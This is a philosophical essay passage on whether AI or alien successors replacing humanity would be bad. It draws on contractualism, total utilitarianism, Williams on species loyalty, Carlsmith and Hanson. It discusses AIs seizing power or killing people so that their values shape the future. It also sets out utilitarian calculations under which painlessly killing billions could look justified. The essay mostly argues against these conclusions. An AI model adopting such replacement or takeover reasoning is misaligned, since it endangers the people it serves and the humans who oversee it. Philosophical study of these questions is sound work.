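A related approach, T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, asks what we can justify to each person. It holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals' own reasons count for rejecting a principle, so the overall value of an outcome cannot count by itself. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that, under contractualism, only the pain, deaths and trauma can make it wrong.

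She reasons that we wrong people by ignoring their interests, and someone who never exists has no interests to ignore. A person must exist to have interests, so never existing cannot set those interests back. She adds that if merely possible people could object to not being created, ordinary life would become impermissible, because almost everything we do prevents someone from being born.

This makes replacement easier to defend than extinction without successors. The successors would carry on rational life and civilisation, so even someone who thought the loss of these should count could not object to replacement on that ground. The remaining objection is harm to living people, which may include grief at the end of humanity. Finneron-Burns allows that impersonal values can matter indirectly, since someone who cares deeply about animals could object to a principle that stopped her from living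 by that concern. Someone who has devoted her life to humanity's future might object to a policy of replacement in a similar way. Her objection would be much weaker against other people's free decisions not to have children, because respecting it would mean pressing them to become parents.

Beard and Kaczmarek reject the claim that possible people cannot have reasons of their own. They rely on the idea, from Parfit's last work, that existence can be good for a person without being better for her than never existing. On Parfit's wide person-affecting principle, an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than another outcome would have benefited people. They conclude that a child who would have been glad to be alive may give us a reason of benevolence to create her. They do not say that this reason is as strong as an existing person's claim to help.

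Their reply lets contractualists say that preventing future generations is wrong, but it does not support keeping those generations human. If possible people can have such reasons, then twenty billion possible successors have them too, and each would benefit more from existing than a possible human would. The wide principle therefore favours S over H. Finneron-Burns's narrower view does not favour S, but it does not require anyone to choose H either. Once successors exist, both views protect them as they protect humans, so it would be wrong for later humans to switch them off to make room for their own children.

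### Replaceable people

The total view has a more troubling implication for people already alive. Suppose ten billion humans are halfway through lives that would each contain 60 units of welfare, and somebody could kill them all painlessly. They would lose 30 units each, or 300 billion in total. The resources they would have used could give twenty billion successors half a life each, worth 40 units per successor, or 800 billion in total. On the total view, the killing makes the outcome better, and it is right if acts are judged only by how much welfare they produce.

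Peter Singer described the assumption behind this result in *Practical Ethics*. Under total utilitarianism, sentient beings are like receptacles for something valuable, and breaking one does not matter if its contents can go into another. Philosophers call this the replaceability problem. Singer did not think that people who are aware of their own lives and plan for the future are replaceable in this way.

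In 1984 Dale Jamieson wrote that a utilitarian seems unable to object to painlessly killing everyone alive if equally happy people take our place. Philosophers often reject negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimise suffering, because it seems to recommend killing everyone. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, revives Jamieson's point to argue that this is a double standard, because traditional utilitarianism faces cases at least as bad. In one, Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill all humans or all sentient beings and replace them with new ones, such as sentient machines, who will have slightly more welfare in total. In another, Suboptimal Paradise, the victims live in a world with no suffering.

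Knutsson thinks killing is easier to justify when it prevents something terrible, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, than when it creates extra happiness. Traditional utilitarianism could recommend a replacement that increases suffering if it increases happiness more. His comparison draws on his belief that positive welfare does not exist, which few people share. But people who reject that belief can still agree that creating happier machines is a weak justification for killing eight billion people.

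One of several utilitarian replies comes from Torbjörn Tännsjö, whom Knutsson quotes. He hopes for a sky in which every star is a blissful robot, and asks why we should not make way for beings who can live far better lives. But he seems to imagine a gradual and peaceful change, so his view does not excuse killing anybody.

A more practical reply is that killing everyone would almost never produce the best results. Knutsson grants that a traditional utilitarian would plausibly favour a careful and peaceful approach to advanced AI, since a failed attempt at replacement could prevent vast amounts of welfare or cause vast suffering. But he adds that an agent might one day be confident enough in an AI's values to conclude that replacement would be best. Utilitarians can also say that good people should train themselves never to consider such killings. Knutsson objects that this changes how people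 should deliberate but doesn't change which act is right, and that the best disposition for a dictator or corporate leader might include being willing to kill when enough is at stake.

### What the separate value of each person protects

The philosopher Richard Chappell argues in *Value Receptacles* that utilitarians need not treat people as receptacles for happiness. A utilitarian could value happiness itself and care about people only as places where it occurs, or could hold that Bob's happiness is good because it is good for Bob. On the second view, one relieves Bob's pain for his sake.

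Chappell argues that each person's welfare is a separate final good. In his example, Connie has enough antidote to save only one of two poisoning victims, and saving either would do equal good. She would be making a moral mistake if she felt as indifferent as she would between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. She ought to feel torn, because each person gives her a distinct reason to act, and whatever she does, she will have something to regret for the sake of the one who dies. Chappell says utilitarians can agree if they value each person's welfare separately, and not only the sum.

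This is a good answer to the charge that utilitarians must see people as interchangeable, but it doesn't show that utilitarians may never replace some people with others. Chappell accepts that a large benefit to one person can outweigh a smaller harm to another, though the harm is still regrettable. In an earlier blog discussion, *equal vs identical value*, Chappell (2009) agreed with a commenter that people may be replaceable without being mere receptacles for value. Someone who killed ten billion people and mourned each of them separately could still conclude that the gain to their successors was worth it.

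Elsewhere in the paper, Chappell suggests a further reason to protect the living: death is bad in a way that failing to create a life is not, because it cuts short people's plans and projects. In the example above, the killing gained 800 billion units and lost 300 billion, so thwarted plans would outweigh the net gain of 500 billion if they counted for more than 50 units a person. That is nearly as much as a whole human life at 60. If humans would otherwise have continued for ten more generations at H's level, each generation of successors would add another 1,000 billion to the net gain, and the thwarted plans would have to count for more than 1,050 units a person. A theory that forbids such killing outright does not depend on these figures.

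Chappell's account gives even less reason to preserve the human species. It treats each living person as a separate good, but this does not extend to the children they might have. Chappell thinks we cannot care about merely possible people for their own sakes, though we might care, for the sake of the world, that they come to exist. If Bill or Max could have a happy child, but not both, we can prefer the child with the better prospects and still regret the absence of the other. Likewise, someone choosing between successors and human children would have just as much reason to regret the absence of whichever group they did not choose. If everyone alive today dies of old age and leaves only successors, they lose nothing through the replacement, except perhaps a hope that humanity would continue.

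His argument suggests a possible defense of preserving the species. He assumes for illustration that individual works of art are valuable for their own sake, so that a painting and an equally great sculpture are distinct goods. If humanity were a good of that kind, its loss would be regrettable even in a world full of successors. But this claim about the value of humanity could not be derived from the welfare of individual humans.

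### Questions that welfare comparisons leave open

Nobody knows which population axiology is correct, so one might weigh each by how likely it is to be true. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that as the number of lives at stake grows, this method increasingly favours what the total and critical-level views recommend, even for someone who thinks those views unlikely. Suppose a person gives the total view a 5% chance and a person-affecting view 95%, and measures value on the same scale for both. Killing ten billion people halfway through their lives destroys 300 billion units of value on either view. The gains to successors count only on the total view, but after six further generations their expected value is 340 billion units, which is more than the loss.

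A 5% chance hardly seems enough to justify killing ten billion people. One can doubt the method, or that such different theories share a common scale. The simpler response is that Greaves and Ord's result only ranks outcomes, so someone can accept it and still think that people have a right not to be killed.

If successors are more numerous and better off than the humans they replace, their future is better on the total, average and critical-level views, and person-affecting views give no reason to prefer humans who do not yet exist. Someone who still thinks that S lacks something must either find value in humanity apart from anyone's welfare or appeal to a reason that humans have because they are human. Mogensen mentions another possible concern, that the future should develop from our values through changes we could endorse. Successors might not meet this condition even if they were happy,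 though very strange ones might.

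## The alien invasion case

Alexander uses a story to explain why he still feels uneasy about successors who are conscious individuals with their own art and philosophy. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, he imagines that scientists detect a massive alien fleet heading for Earth. They translate some intercepted messages and learn that the aliens plan to kill every human and take the planet's resources. The aliens' technology is far ahead of ours, but a trick from science fiction might defeat them, such as the microbes in *The War of the Worlds* or the computer virus in *Independence Day*. Alexander asks whether we should use such a trick if we could, and bets that even Larry Page would side with the humans.

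The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably have hopes and dreams too, so siding with humans might look like the speciesism that Page complained about. Alexander answers that nobody is racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out Native Americans, and that it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting it. He thinks the basic rights to "life, liberty, and property" settle the matter. He adds that if the aliens want to kill us, they are not as superior as they think. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if the AI did not want to replace us by force.

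The comparison works well because the colonists and the Native Americans belonged to the same species. If the Native Americans' right to resist is just as clear, we can explain that right without appealing to species. Reversing the roles supports the same conclusion. Suppose a human fleet left a dying Earth to exterminate the inhabitants of another planet. Those inhabitants would surely have a right to fight back, and a decent human who learned of the plan might help them.

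In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Carlsmith recounts a related exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, and the podcaster Lex Fridman. Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens whose society has an equivalent of factory farming. Fridman eventually agreed that he would not kill them all while escaping. Carlsmith's explanation is that decent people give some weight to what others want, even when those others have different values and are too weak to defend themselves.

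### What the right to resist proves

Alexander's story supports a short argument:

1. Humans may resist the aliens, by force if necessary.
2. The aliens are conscious, and their lives are valuable.
3. So being conscious and valuable is not enough to entitle anyone to replace us.

The conclusion settles what we should do but not which outcome would be better, since the aliens might still make better use of the Earth than we would.

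The replaceability problem gives total utilitarians a reason to doubt the first premise. If the aliens were happier and more numerous than we are, then on their view defeating the fleet would make things worse. Most people will probably take this as a reason to doubt that total well-being determines what anyone may do.

Another doubt is that our urge to fight may come from its value as a deterrent. A country that always resists is less likely to be attacked, so a habit of resistance can be worth having even if some wars are hopeless. But if the fleet will not turn back and nobody else is watching, fighting deters no one, and the urge may be misleading us. Deterrence is not the only reason to resist, though, since a castaway on a desert island may fight off a murderous stranger even though nobody will ever hear about it. Deterrence may also matter more than it seems, because aliens who could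 predict that we would give up once the fleet had set off would have had more reason to send it.

The right to resist also has limits that are easy to miss in the story. Suppose the fleet carries fifty billion colonists, most of them asleep and many of them children who never chose the voyage. A computer virus that disabled the engines would be much easier to justify than a microbe that killed everyone on board. If the microbe were the only defence, even a firm believer in rights might hesitate to use it, because self-defence usually justifies killing attackers but not the children they brought with them.

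### What the case mixes together

At least six things in the story might explain why people side with the humans. The aliens kill people, take what belongs to others, and do so without anyone's consent. The humans are acting in self-defence, which permits force that would otherwise be wrong. The aliens' plan is evidence of bad character, and their victims are human.

*X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* (2025) lists fourteen reasons to fear an invasion, including pollution, disease, forced labour, torture and accidental extermination. The first five on the list are enough to make almost anyone want to resist. All fourteen are ways of harming people or the places they live in. The list does not include the mere fact that whoever lived here afterwards would not be human.

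The aliens' bad character also complicates the case, because it may give an impartial person a reason to side with the humans. Beings who would exterminate a species for its resources may also be cruel to one another and to whomever they meet next, so she might expect their future to be worse. But this inference is not very secure. Many people alive today are descended from conquerors who did terrible things, and their lives are no less worth living for it. The aliens' descendants might likewise be gentle and ashamed of the invasion.

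Carlsmith, writing a few days before Alexander, separates two worries about AI that the alien story combines. One is that AIs will kill people, steal their property and overthrow their governments. The other is that AIs will gain power in some way that lets their values shape the future instead of ours. Nearly every society has strong rules against killing and theft, and those rules permit a forceful defence. You may kill an intruder who breaks into your home to kill you if that is necessary and proportionate, but you may not kill an innocent bystander to save your own life. It is much less clear what ordinary liberal principles imply if the AIs never attack anybody.

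Carlsmith imagines a society like ours with an extra group of humans, who appeared in the sixties and love paperclips. They are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, but they spend most of their money on making paperclips, which they stack in their gardens and garages. Their neighbours may think this is a waste, but a liberal leaves them alone, just as she leaves alone Maria next door, who collects stamps, and Jim, who watches bad television while drunk. Carlsmith calls a wish to control what other people do with what is properly theirs a "meddling preference". He stresses that he does not expect misaligned AIs to behave like this group.

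We can extend Carlsmith's example. Suppose the paperclip lovers have many children, save carefully and buy land whenever anyone offers it for sale. After three centuries, they own nearly everything. They have violated nobody's rights, yet the future belongs to people with very different values. If liberal principles permit this when the new owners make paperclips, it is hard to see how they could forbid it when the new owners fill the world with friendship, music and science. Someone who still objects needs a reason other than Alexander's rights to life, liberty and property.

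Alexander's explanation therefore doesn't quite fit his unease, which he felt even about the best successors he could imagine, who need not attack anybody. In the alien case, the fleet's attack alone would justify fighting, so the case supports a right to resist. Testing whether human survival matters in itself requires a case without violence.

### Changing one thing at a time

Three people with different views might judge each new version of the story. A defender of rights objects only when someone violates them. An impartial welfarist judges outcomes by how well everyone's life goes. A defender of human survival thinks a world without humans lacks something, however well others live in it. In each version, the aliens will do at least as well on Earth as humans would have done.

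**Painless sterilisation.** The aliens release a gas that leaves everybody healthy but infertile, and then wait a century for the last humans to die of old age. They kill nobody, but they still wrong people by sterilising them without their consent.

The defender of rights would object strongly, because sterilising even one person against her will is a grave wrong. She would allow force to prevent it, though perhaps not the destruction of the whole fleet. The welfarist would count the grief of people who wanted children and the difficulty of growing old with no young people to help. If ten billion people each lost 10 units of welfare, the total loss would be 100 billion units. In the earlier example, the successors' welfare exceeded that of the next human generation by 1,000 billion units, so the welfarist would accept the exchange if she judged only by the total. The defender of human survival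 has two complaints, one about the violation and one about the end of humanity. Most people would condemn the aliens for the violation alone, so we learn little from this variant about whether the second complaint has any weight.

**Persuasion.** The aliens stay in orbit, explain how they would live on Earth, answer questions honestly, and convince people to have no children. This removes the violation if the persuasion is fair. Fairness may be hard to achieve, because aliens much cleverer than us might be able to convince us of almost anything, and someone who is tricked into agreeing has not really consented. In a similar case from Alexander's optimistic story, humans may die out because sexbots are more fun than real relationships, and though no one is forced, it is not clear that anyone has chosen extinction.

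Persuasion would also have to work on almost everybody. If it failed with one person in ten thousand, 800,000 of today's eight billion people would still want to continue, which is probably enough to keep the species going. The defender of rights would insist that the aliens leave these people and their land alone. If everyone freely agreed, she would have no complaint. The welfarist would welcome that agreement and might help the aliens persuade people.

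Bernard Williams imagined fair-minded aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us, and asked which side a human should take. The defender of human survival would regret our extinction even if everyone agreed to it. She could argue against the aliens, have children and encourage others to do the same, but she could not force anyone to become a parent.

**An empty Earth.** An asteroid kills everyone. A thousand years later, aliens find the planet, settle there and flourish. The deaths are terrible, but the aliens did not cause them and have taken nothing from anyone alive. The defender of rights has no complaint against them, except perhaps if they treat our graves and monuments carelessly. For the welfarist, the aliens' happy lives replace those the asteroid prevented. The defender of human survival can also be glad that the aliens came, while denying that their arrival makes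 up for everything that was lost.

Their disagreement would affect what they did before the impact. Suppose ten thousand people could survive in a shelter. If they live, their descendants will repopulate the Earth and the aliens will never settle there. If they die, the aliens will build an equally happy civilisation. The welfarist would want to save the ten thousand for their own sake, as she would if they were caught in a flood. Parfit thought that far more than their own lives depended on the last survivors of a nuclear war. The welfarist would not think this about the people in the shelter, because the aliens would make up for the missing generations. The defender of human survival would still think that something more was at stake. Anyone who agrees with the defender cannot explain why by pointing to murder or theft.

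In one hypothetical case, aliens, humans or nobody will fill a galaxy so far away that nothing there can ever affect the Earth. Nobody lives there yet, so whoever arrives will displace no one. The defender of rights has no preference, since no one has a claim to the galaxy. The welfarist prefers either civilisation to an empty galaxy, and favours whichever would have better lives.

A defender of human survival should answer differently depending on what happens on Earth. If humans are safe here, sending more of them to the galaxy would increase their number, but the species would survive either way, so she could happily leave the galaxy to the aliens. If the Earth is doomed and the galaxy is humanity's only refuge, she has a reason to prefer humans even if the aliens would live equally well. This version is probably the cleanest test of her view, because it involves no killing, theft or injustice,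 and the only difference is whether any humans remain.

### How good would an alien future be?

It is hard to imagine the galaxy without guessing what the aliens are like. They might have spaceships and advanced science but feel nothing, in which case a galaxy full of them might be worth little more than an empty one. They might be conscious but care only about arranging matter in a pattern we would find pointless. Or they might build a civilisation so strange that we would need years to understand why it was wonderful.

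Natural selection would have shaped the aliens as it shaped us, which gives some reason for hope. A species that had to cooperate and raise its young might care about friendship and family in some recognisable way. But similarity could also make the outcome worse, because aliens who know what pain is can be deliberately cruel. A species that feels nothing and cares about nothing we value would have little interest in creating either joy or torment.

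According to *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, researchers have made progress in estimating how common intelligent life is, but have barely compared how much value different civilisations would produce.

This uncertainty gives people a reason other than loyalty to their species to choose humans. Suppose the galaxy contains a timid species that has not yet invented the wheel. The aliens would probably exterminate it, while humans might protect it. Someone who chose humans for this reason would be acting on a human value, concern for everyone, including creatures nothing like us. She would choose the aliens if she learned that they were kinder. To be evidence that human survival matters in itself, a preference for humans in the distant galaxy would have to persist when the aliens are just as kind and their civilisation is just as good.

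A galaxy divided between humans and aliens might also be better than one that belonged entirely to either. If they met, they could learn things that neither would have discovered alone, and many people find the idea of such a meeting thrilling. But this is as much a reason to want aliens to survive as to want humans to survive.

### How AI successors differ from invaders

**The AIs do not exist yet.** The aliens in the fleet are already alive, so stopping them may mean killing billions of people with plans and families, while deciding not to build artificial successors kills no one. Refusing to create AI successors is therefore much easier to justify than destroying the fleet. The difference is greatest on a person-affecting view and smaller on the total view, but even the reason of benevolence that Beard and Kaczmarek defend falls well short of a right to be created.

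We may also choose which beings to create. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants to fill the world with paperclips. Someone diverts it towards another button, which creates Bill, who believes in moral duties. Diverting the boulder does not brainwash Sally, because she does not exist. Carlsmith adds that worries about brainwashing are more serious for present-day AI training, because it does not look like creating a mind from scratch. Once artificial successors exist and are conscious, they have the same protection as the aliens would.

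The comparison with self-defence is also weaker because the AIs do not exist and so have not attacked anybody. The freedom to refuse to build them is more like the freedom not to have children than the right to shoot an invader.

**We can shape AI successors.** People facing the fleet can only fight, surrender or negotiate. *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* points out that humans will have opportunities to influence AI that they would not have with aliens. This counts in favour of accepting AI successors, because we could try to make them kind and happy. It also gives us less excuse for accepting bad ones, because "it was them or nobody" is a poor defence when there is still time to design something better. We would be partly to blame for what murderous machines did if we had built them carelessly, whereas a murderous fleet would be the aliens' fault.

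**AIs may inherit our culture.** The economist Robin Hanson attacked the comparison with aliens in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), five months before Alexander's post. He argues that human-level AIs will be our descendants rather than rival aliens. He defines "genes" broadly, as whatever parts of us shape our behaviour and our descendants' behaviour, and says that for at least ten thousand years most of these have been in our culture rather than our DNA. He says we are now giving AIs tendencies towards laughter, love, art, law and liberty, which they will tend to pass on to the AIs they build. Hanson concludes that fighting them because they seem strange would be a huge evolutionary mistake.

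Hanson offers an analogy. Suppose someone said that nobody should ever leave Earth, because space is so large that the people living there would eventually dominate and might kill everyone on Earth. He thinks this is confused. It may make sense to take sides once there are both Earth people and space people. But before anyone has left, the space people are some of our descendants, and evolution gives us no general reason to be hostile to them.

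Hanson's argument gives people a reason to see AIs as less foreign, but it does not show that people should give way to them. Natural selection favours having descendants, but few people think a nun makes a moral mistake by having none. Parents have every right to stop a son who tries to poison them for their house, even though he is their descendant. Hanson also complains that people who fear AI treat it as an alien "other". Carlsmith replies that it is wrong to fear Bob just because he is different, but reasonable to keep him away from power if the difference is that he likes to murder people.

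Hanson would answer that AIs won't be like Alexander's invaders. He expects them to resemble us because we will design them to fill human roles, and he expects laws and social pressure to restrain them as they restrain humans. Carlsmith thinks this is too hasty, because an AI that does human jobs well may not have human values, and the law may not protect humans once AIs hold most of the power. If Hanson is right, AI successors are unlikely to invade, so Alexander's fleet is the wrong comparison. But if they do attack, their knowledge of our songs and laws will do little to help the victims.

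Inheritance matters more when nobody is attacked. Someone who feels a loss when strangers settle an empty Earth might feel it less if the settlers had grown up with human stories and carried on human projects, since more of what she loved would have survived. Or she might feel that no amount of inheritance was enough, because she wanted humans to enjoy the stories.

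## Whether loyalty to one's species is a prejudice

Suppose someone would rather leave the last habitable galaxy to humans than to aliens who are just as kind and would live just as well. She cannot appeal to rights or welfare, so her remaining reason is that the humans are her own kind. Peter Singer, whose 1975 book *Animal Liberation* made speciesism a central topic of animal ethics, would call this preference a prejudice.

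Bernard Williams defended loyalty to one's species in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He thought that "it's a human being" is a reason in its own right, and that people who ask for a better reason don't have one themselves.

### Williams's argument

Williams began with the old idea that creatures have a place on a cosmic scale of importance. Many Renaissance writers put humans near the top. Luther thought humans were wretched, but he also thought God was centrally concerned with their wretchedness, which still made them very important. Williams suspected that Bertrand Russell was still using the scale when he dwelt on how tiny and short-lived we are. But if the universe has no point of view, there is no such scale, and humans are neither important nor unimportant to the universe. They are important to other humans, and someone who favours humans need not claim more than that.

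A critic may still ask for a reason to favour humans. Williams replied that we already treat being human as a reason. If we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, we send all the help we can without first asking how clever they are. He thought racism and sexism usually work differently. Racists and sexists seldom offered "he's black" or "she's a woman" as a complete justification. They either gave no explanation or, when pressed for one, claimed that black people or women were less intelligent or less moral. These claims were false and helped to keep the discrimination going. People who favour humans don't usually look for support of this kind, and Williams doubted that they could find any. Humans have literature and technology, but insects have diversified in ways that are just as amazing, and there is no standard independent of us for ranking one achievement above the other.

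Singer thinks killing a human is usually worse than killing an animal because humans are usually persons, with self-awareness, rationality, autonomy and a moral sense. He thinks we should check whether each individual has these properties. Williams asked why they should count if being human does not. If they count because we value them, then we also value being human. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, then the argument again assumes a cosmic scale of value, one that favors properties most humans happen to have.

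The same challenge applies to the impartial case for successors. Someone who says that a future of happier machines is better, whatever any human feels about it, must explain to Williams whom it is better for, or from what point of view. But the challenge is weaker than he thought. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of university teaching notes, points out that people who deny that humans matter more are also judging from a human point of view. A woman who thinks a machine's pain is as bad as her own is still judging as a human, and her reason may simply be what pain is like.

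Williams also attacked the ideal observer, an imaginary judge who takes in all the world's suffering equally and whose outlook is supposed to correct our bias. He thought that taking in every creature's suffering at once, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone guided by it would annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu replied that this observer overlooks happiness. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers that happiness might be little consolation, and compares the observer to Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who would not agree to build a happy world on the torture of one child.

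This part of the argument doesn't help the case for human survival. If the observer's horror is a guide to what we should do, we should prefer an empty planet to one full of humans. If it isn't, impartial judgements could still be true even though impartial concern would be unbearable. A health minister, for example, can know that ten thousand deaths are worse than one without grieving for each person who died.

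### Which side are you on?

Williams found hostile invaders an easy case, so he imagined aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much more experienced than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's species or culture leads to conflict, so they offer to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans collaborate, while others organise resistance under the slogan "Defend humanity", much as Basque separatists appeal to Basque identity. Williams argues that we would all understand the slogan, and that loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea we already have. In his view, we rarely spell it out only because no other creature on Earth could appeal to its own species in reply.

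In Williams's harder version of the case, the aliens, who are fair-minded and know our history, conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until somebody removes us. He thought a believer in universal principles might agree, though he didn't claim that she would have to, or that good aliens would think this. If she were reluctant, he didn't see how she could be sure that her reluctance wasn't another self-serving prejudice. He wrote that the only question left at that point seems to be "Which side are you on?"

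In a 2009 passage quoted by Grau, Singer wrote that we should reject the tribal instinct and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He considers it far-fetched that a fair judge could ever decide that our species had to be removed. But if that really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he would accept it.

Singer's answer leaves open whether loyalty to one's species can help make an act right. Suppose a woman learns that her brother has committed a minor fraud, and a friend asks whether she will report him. If she says "I'll do what is right," the friend still doesn't know whether his being her brother counts. Williams thought that loyalty is one of the things that can make an act right, so he could give Singer's answer and still fight the aliens. Singer also had in mind a humanity that causes terrible misery. Removing humans is harder to accept when they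 are doing no great harm and the only complaint against them is that others would be happier.

Julian Savulescu gave a longer reply in 2010. He granted that a person facing removal may resist out of self-interest even if morality requires her to give way, just as a soldier might have most reason to desert. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams had asked whether a believer in universal principles could justify resistance on moral grounds. Self-interest also gives a living person a reason not to die but no reason to care whether there are humans in three hundred years. Savulescu's resister would therefore have almost no reason to oppose a peaceful replacement in which everyone dies of old age. He seems to accept this, since he concludes that there might be reason to choose far better lives over the continuation of our species.

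Savulescu also thought that Williams's account of reasons would permit anything. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach it by sound deliberation from what she already cares about. Savulescu objected that parents who didn't care about their children would then have no reason to. Grau replies that deliberation can lead people to conclusions far from their initial concerns, because Williams counted loyalties, emotions and projects among the things people reason from, and let them use imagination in their reasoning.

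Even on Grau's reading, Williams cannot guarantee that every human has a reason to be loyal. Larry Page may have thought hard about humanity and felt no special attachment to it. If so, Williams could say that Page was wrong to call Musk prejudiced, but not that Page must take Musk's side.

### The biological species and the everyday human being

Savulescu's most persistent complaint is that species membership is arbitrary. He says that being human amounts to having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed with certain creatures, and that neither matters morally. He imagines us discovering that half the people on Earth, including our neighbours, husbands and wives, have always been made of silicon rather than carbon. He thinks we wouldn't be much bothered, and concludes that species doesn't matter to us.

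Grau concludes instead that moral weight belongs to the everyday idea of a human being, which people had long before anyone knew about chromosomes. The silicon people would fall under this idea, so the example only shows that the biological classification is unimportant. Travis Timmerman devised two other cases that support Grau, which Jaquet discusses in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really* (2025). A baby called Anomaly has human parents and looks human, but a mutation means that she could never have children with a human, and she will never be cleverer than a dog. Irene is a woman with a severe cognitive disability. A mad scientist's chemicals make her look exactly like a dog, but her DNA stays human. Any biological definition will exclude one of them. Timmerman expects self-described speciesists to see this and give up their view, but Jaquet, who opposes speciesism, expects them to insist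 that both are obviously human.

Cora Diamond had already looked for the everyday idea in what people do. She noted that we don't eat our dead, although a corpse is neither rational nor sentient. Grau uses her example against Savulescu, who argued that we disconnect the feeding tubes of people with severe brain damage because we value persons and not humans as such. If our habits are evidence of what we value, Savulescu also has to account for how we treat the dead. *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice* (Diamond 2018) argues that critics such as Singer and Jeff McMahan misunderstood Williams's essay, and connects the essay with his wider criticisms of moral theory. Grau similarly describes a clash between philosophers who will revise common practice when a theory requires it and philosophers who trust the practice more than the theory.

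This defence answers the charge of arbitrariness, but it makes the loyalty a much weaker reason to oppose replacement. If half of humanity could turn out to be silicon and still be human, neither flesh nor descent is essential. Artificial successors who had faces, grew up in families, made jokes and buried their dead might well come to count as human in the everyday sense. Someone loyal to humanity in that sense would then have no reason to think these successors had ended it. But the everyday idea probably doesn't cover successors who lived as software, ran a thousand times faster than we do and copied themselves whenever they were busy.

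The silicon neighbours also differ from any successor in that we would already love them when we learned the new fact about them, whereas successors would arrive as strangers and have to be accepted. A defender of *Homo sapiens* could say that successors should never be accepted, however they live. But then she is relying on the biological category, and it is fair to ask her Savulescu's question about why chromosomes matter.

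Grau says that being human can matter morally, but he doesn't try to say when or how much. He also allows that a non-human might, in some circumstances, have a moral status equal to or higher than a human's.

### Setiya, Kagan and McMahan

Kieran Setiya defends what he calls humanism, the view that we have reasons to care about human beings that we don't have to care about other animals, and that humans have rights against us that other animals lack. On his view, these reasons and rights extend to people born with severe cognitive disabilities, so they can't depend on intelligence. But Setiya compares humans with other animals, which are very different from a successor who can reason, love and object to how we treat her. A humanist could say that she has the same rights as a human but a weaker claim on our affection, or that she has neither. The second answer is hard to accept if we imagine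 her asking us to justify it.

Shelly Kagan doubts that most people are speciesists. Few readers think Superman's pain matters less because he comes from another planet. People may instead value being a person, or being a modal person, meaning someone who could have been a person even if she isn't one. A girl whose brain injury at birth left her with the mind of a dog could easily have been a person, but a dog could not. This view, modal personism, explains without appeal to species why many people think she matters more than the dog.

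Modal personism gives no reason to favor humans over successors, because the successors in this debate are already persons. At most, it implies that successors should not rank a disabled human below themselves. It also has an odd implication for machines. Suppose engineers stop training a system a week before it would have become a conscious, rational individual. In some sense the system could easily have been a person, so a modal personist might have to give the unfinished program a status close to the injured girl's. The modal personist could reply that the program is not yet anybody, but would then have to explain why the girl already counts as somebody.

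McMahan looks at relations instead of properties and, according to Grau, grants that our special relation to other humans may justify a little partiality. This relation is the most promising source of a reason to favour humans over successors, because it doesn't require humans to be better than anyone else, just as a father can favour his daughter while admitting that the girl next door is cleverer and nicer.

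Special relations have limits, though. A mother may spend her savings on her son's piano lessons even when the money would do far more for a child across town, but she may not take that child's kidney even if her son needs one. If humans have a special relation to each other that they don't have to successors, they may put human projects first and rescue humans first from a fire, but it doesn't follow that they may enslave successors or switch them off.

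### The comparison with racism

Williams was right that racists have usually tried to back up their preferences with claims about intelligence or character. Savulescu replied that racists could simply favour their own race without further justification, just as Williams's humanist favours humans. Grau says this misses the point, because Williams was describing how these attitudes have really worked and admitted that the difference between them doesn't prove the preference for humans innocent. But then the difference can't do much to defend that preference, since a white man who said, "I know they're just as clever and kind as we are, I just prefer whites," would still be a racist.

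Another of Williams's contrasts fails once artificial successors exist. He observed that oppressed humans eventually speak for themselves, while animals never will, so the only question about animals is how we should treat them. A man who thinks the only question about women is how men should treat them is already prejudiced. Artificial successors could argue, organise and make demands. Williams himself said that anyone who met intelligent aliens and asked only how we should treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem. A human who asks only how we should treat conscious machines makes the same mistake, and resembles a racist much more than a meat-eater does.

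Some group loyalties seem more decent than others. Many people would sympathise with a speaker of a dying language who hopes that her people will survive, but would be alarmed by a white man who hopes the same for whites. Williams noticed that critically minded people tend to oppose such loyalty in dominant groups and to approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. He called the reason for this a good question but did not answer it. Part of the explanation is surely that a dominant group can use its loyalty to oppress other people.

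If so, human loyalty may become easier to defend as machines become more powerful. While humans own the machines and decide whether to turn them off, "humans first" is the slogan of the people in charge. If successors owned nearly everything and a few million humans lived on a small part of the Earth, it would sound like the slogan of a threatened minority. This suggests that the racism comparison is mainly a test of what people do with their loyalty, and that a human who only hopes her species will last can pass it.

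### Family, nation and species

It is hard to say what relation all humans share that could make loyalty to the species an acceptable loyalty.

Shared ancestry, the obvious basis for loyalty to humanity, would also give people a reason to favour their own ethnic group over other humans if closer kinship always justified greater loyalty. That is the conclusion defenders of loyalty to humanity most want to avoid. Ancestry also doesn't explain loyalty within families. Parents owe an adopted child everything they would owe a biological one, and a man who discovers a third cousin owes him very little.

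Families instead share a life. The father who goes to his daughter's concert has fed her, worried about her and taught her to ride a bicycle. Nobody has that relation to eight billion others, or to people who will be born in 2500. Family love also attaches to individuals, so it gives the father a reason to look after the daughter he has, but not to have three more. If species loyalty is like family loyalty, it gives us a reason to protect the humans who already exist, but little reason to want others to follow them.

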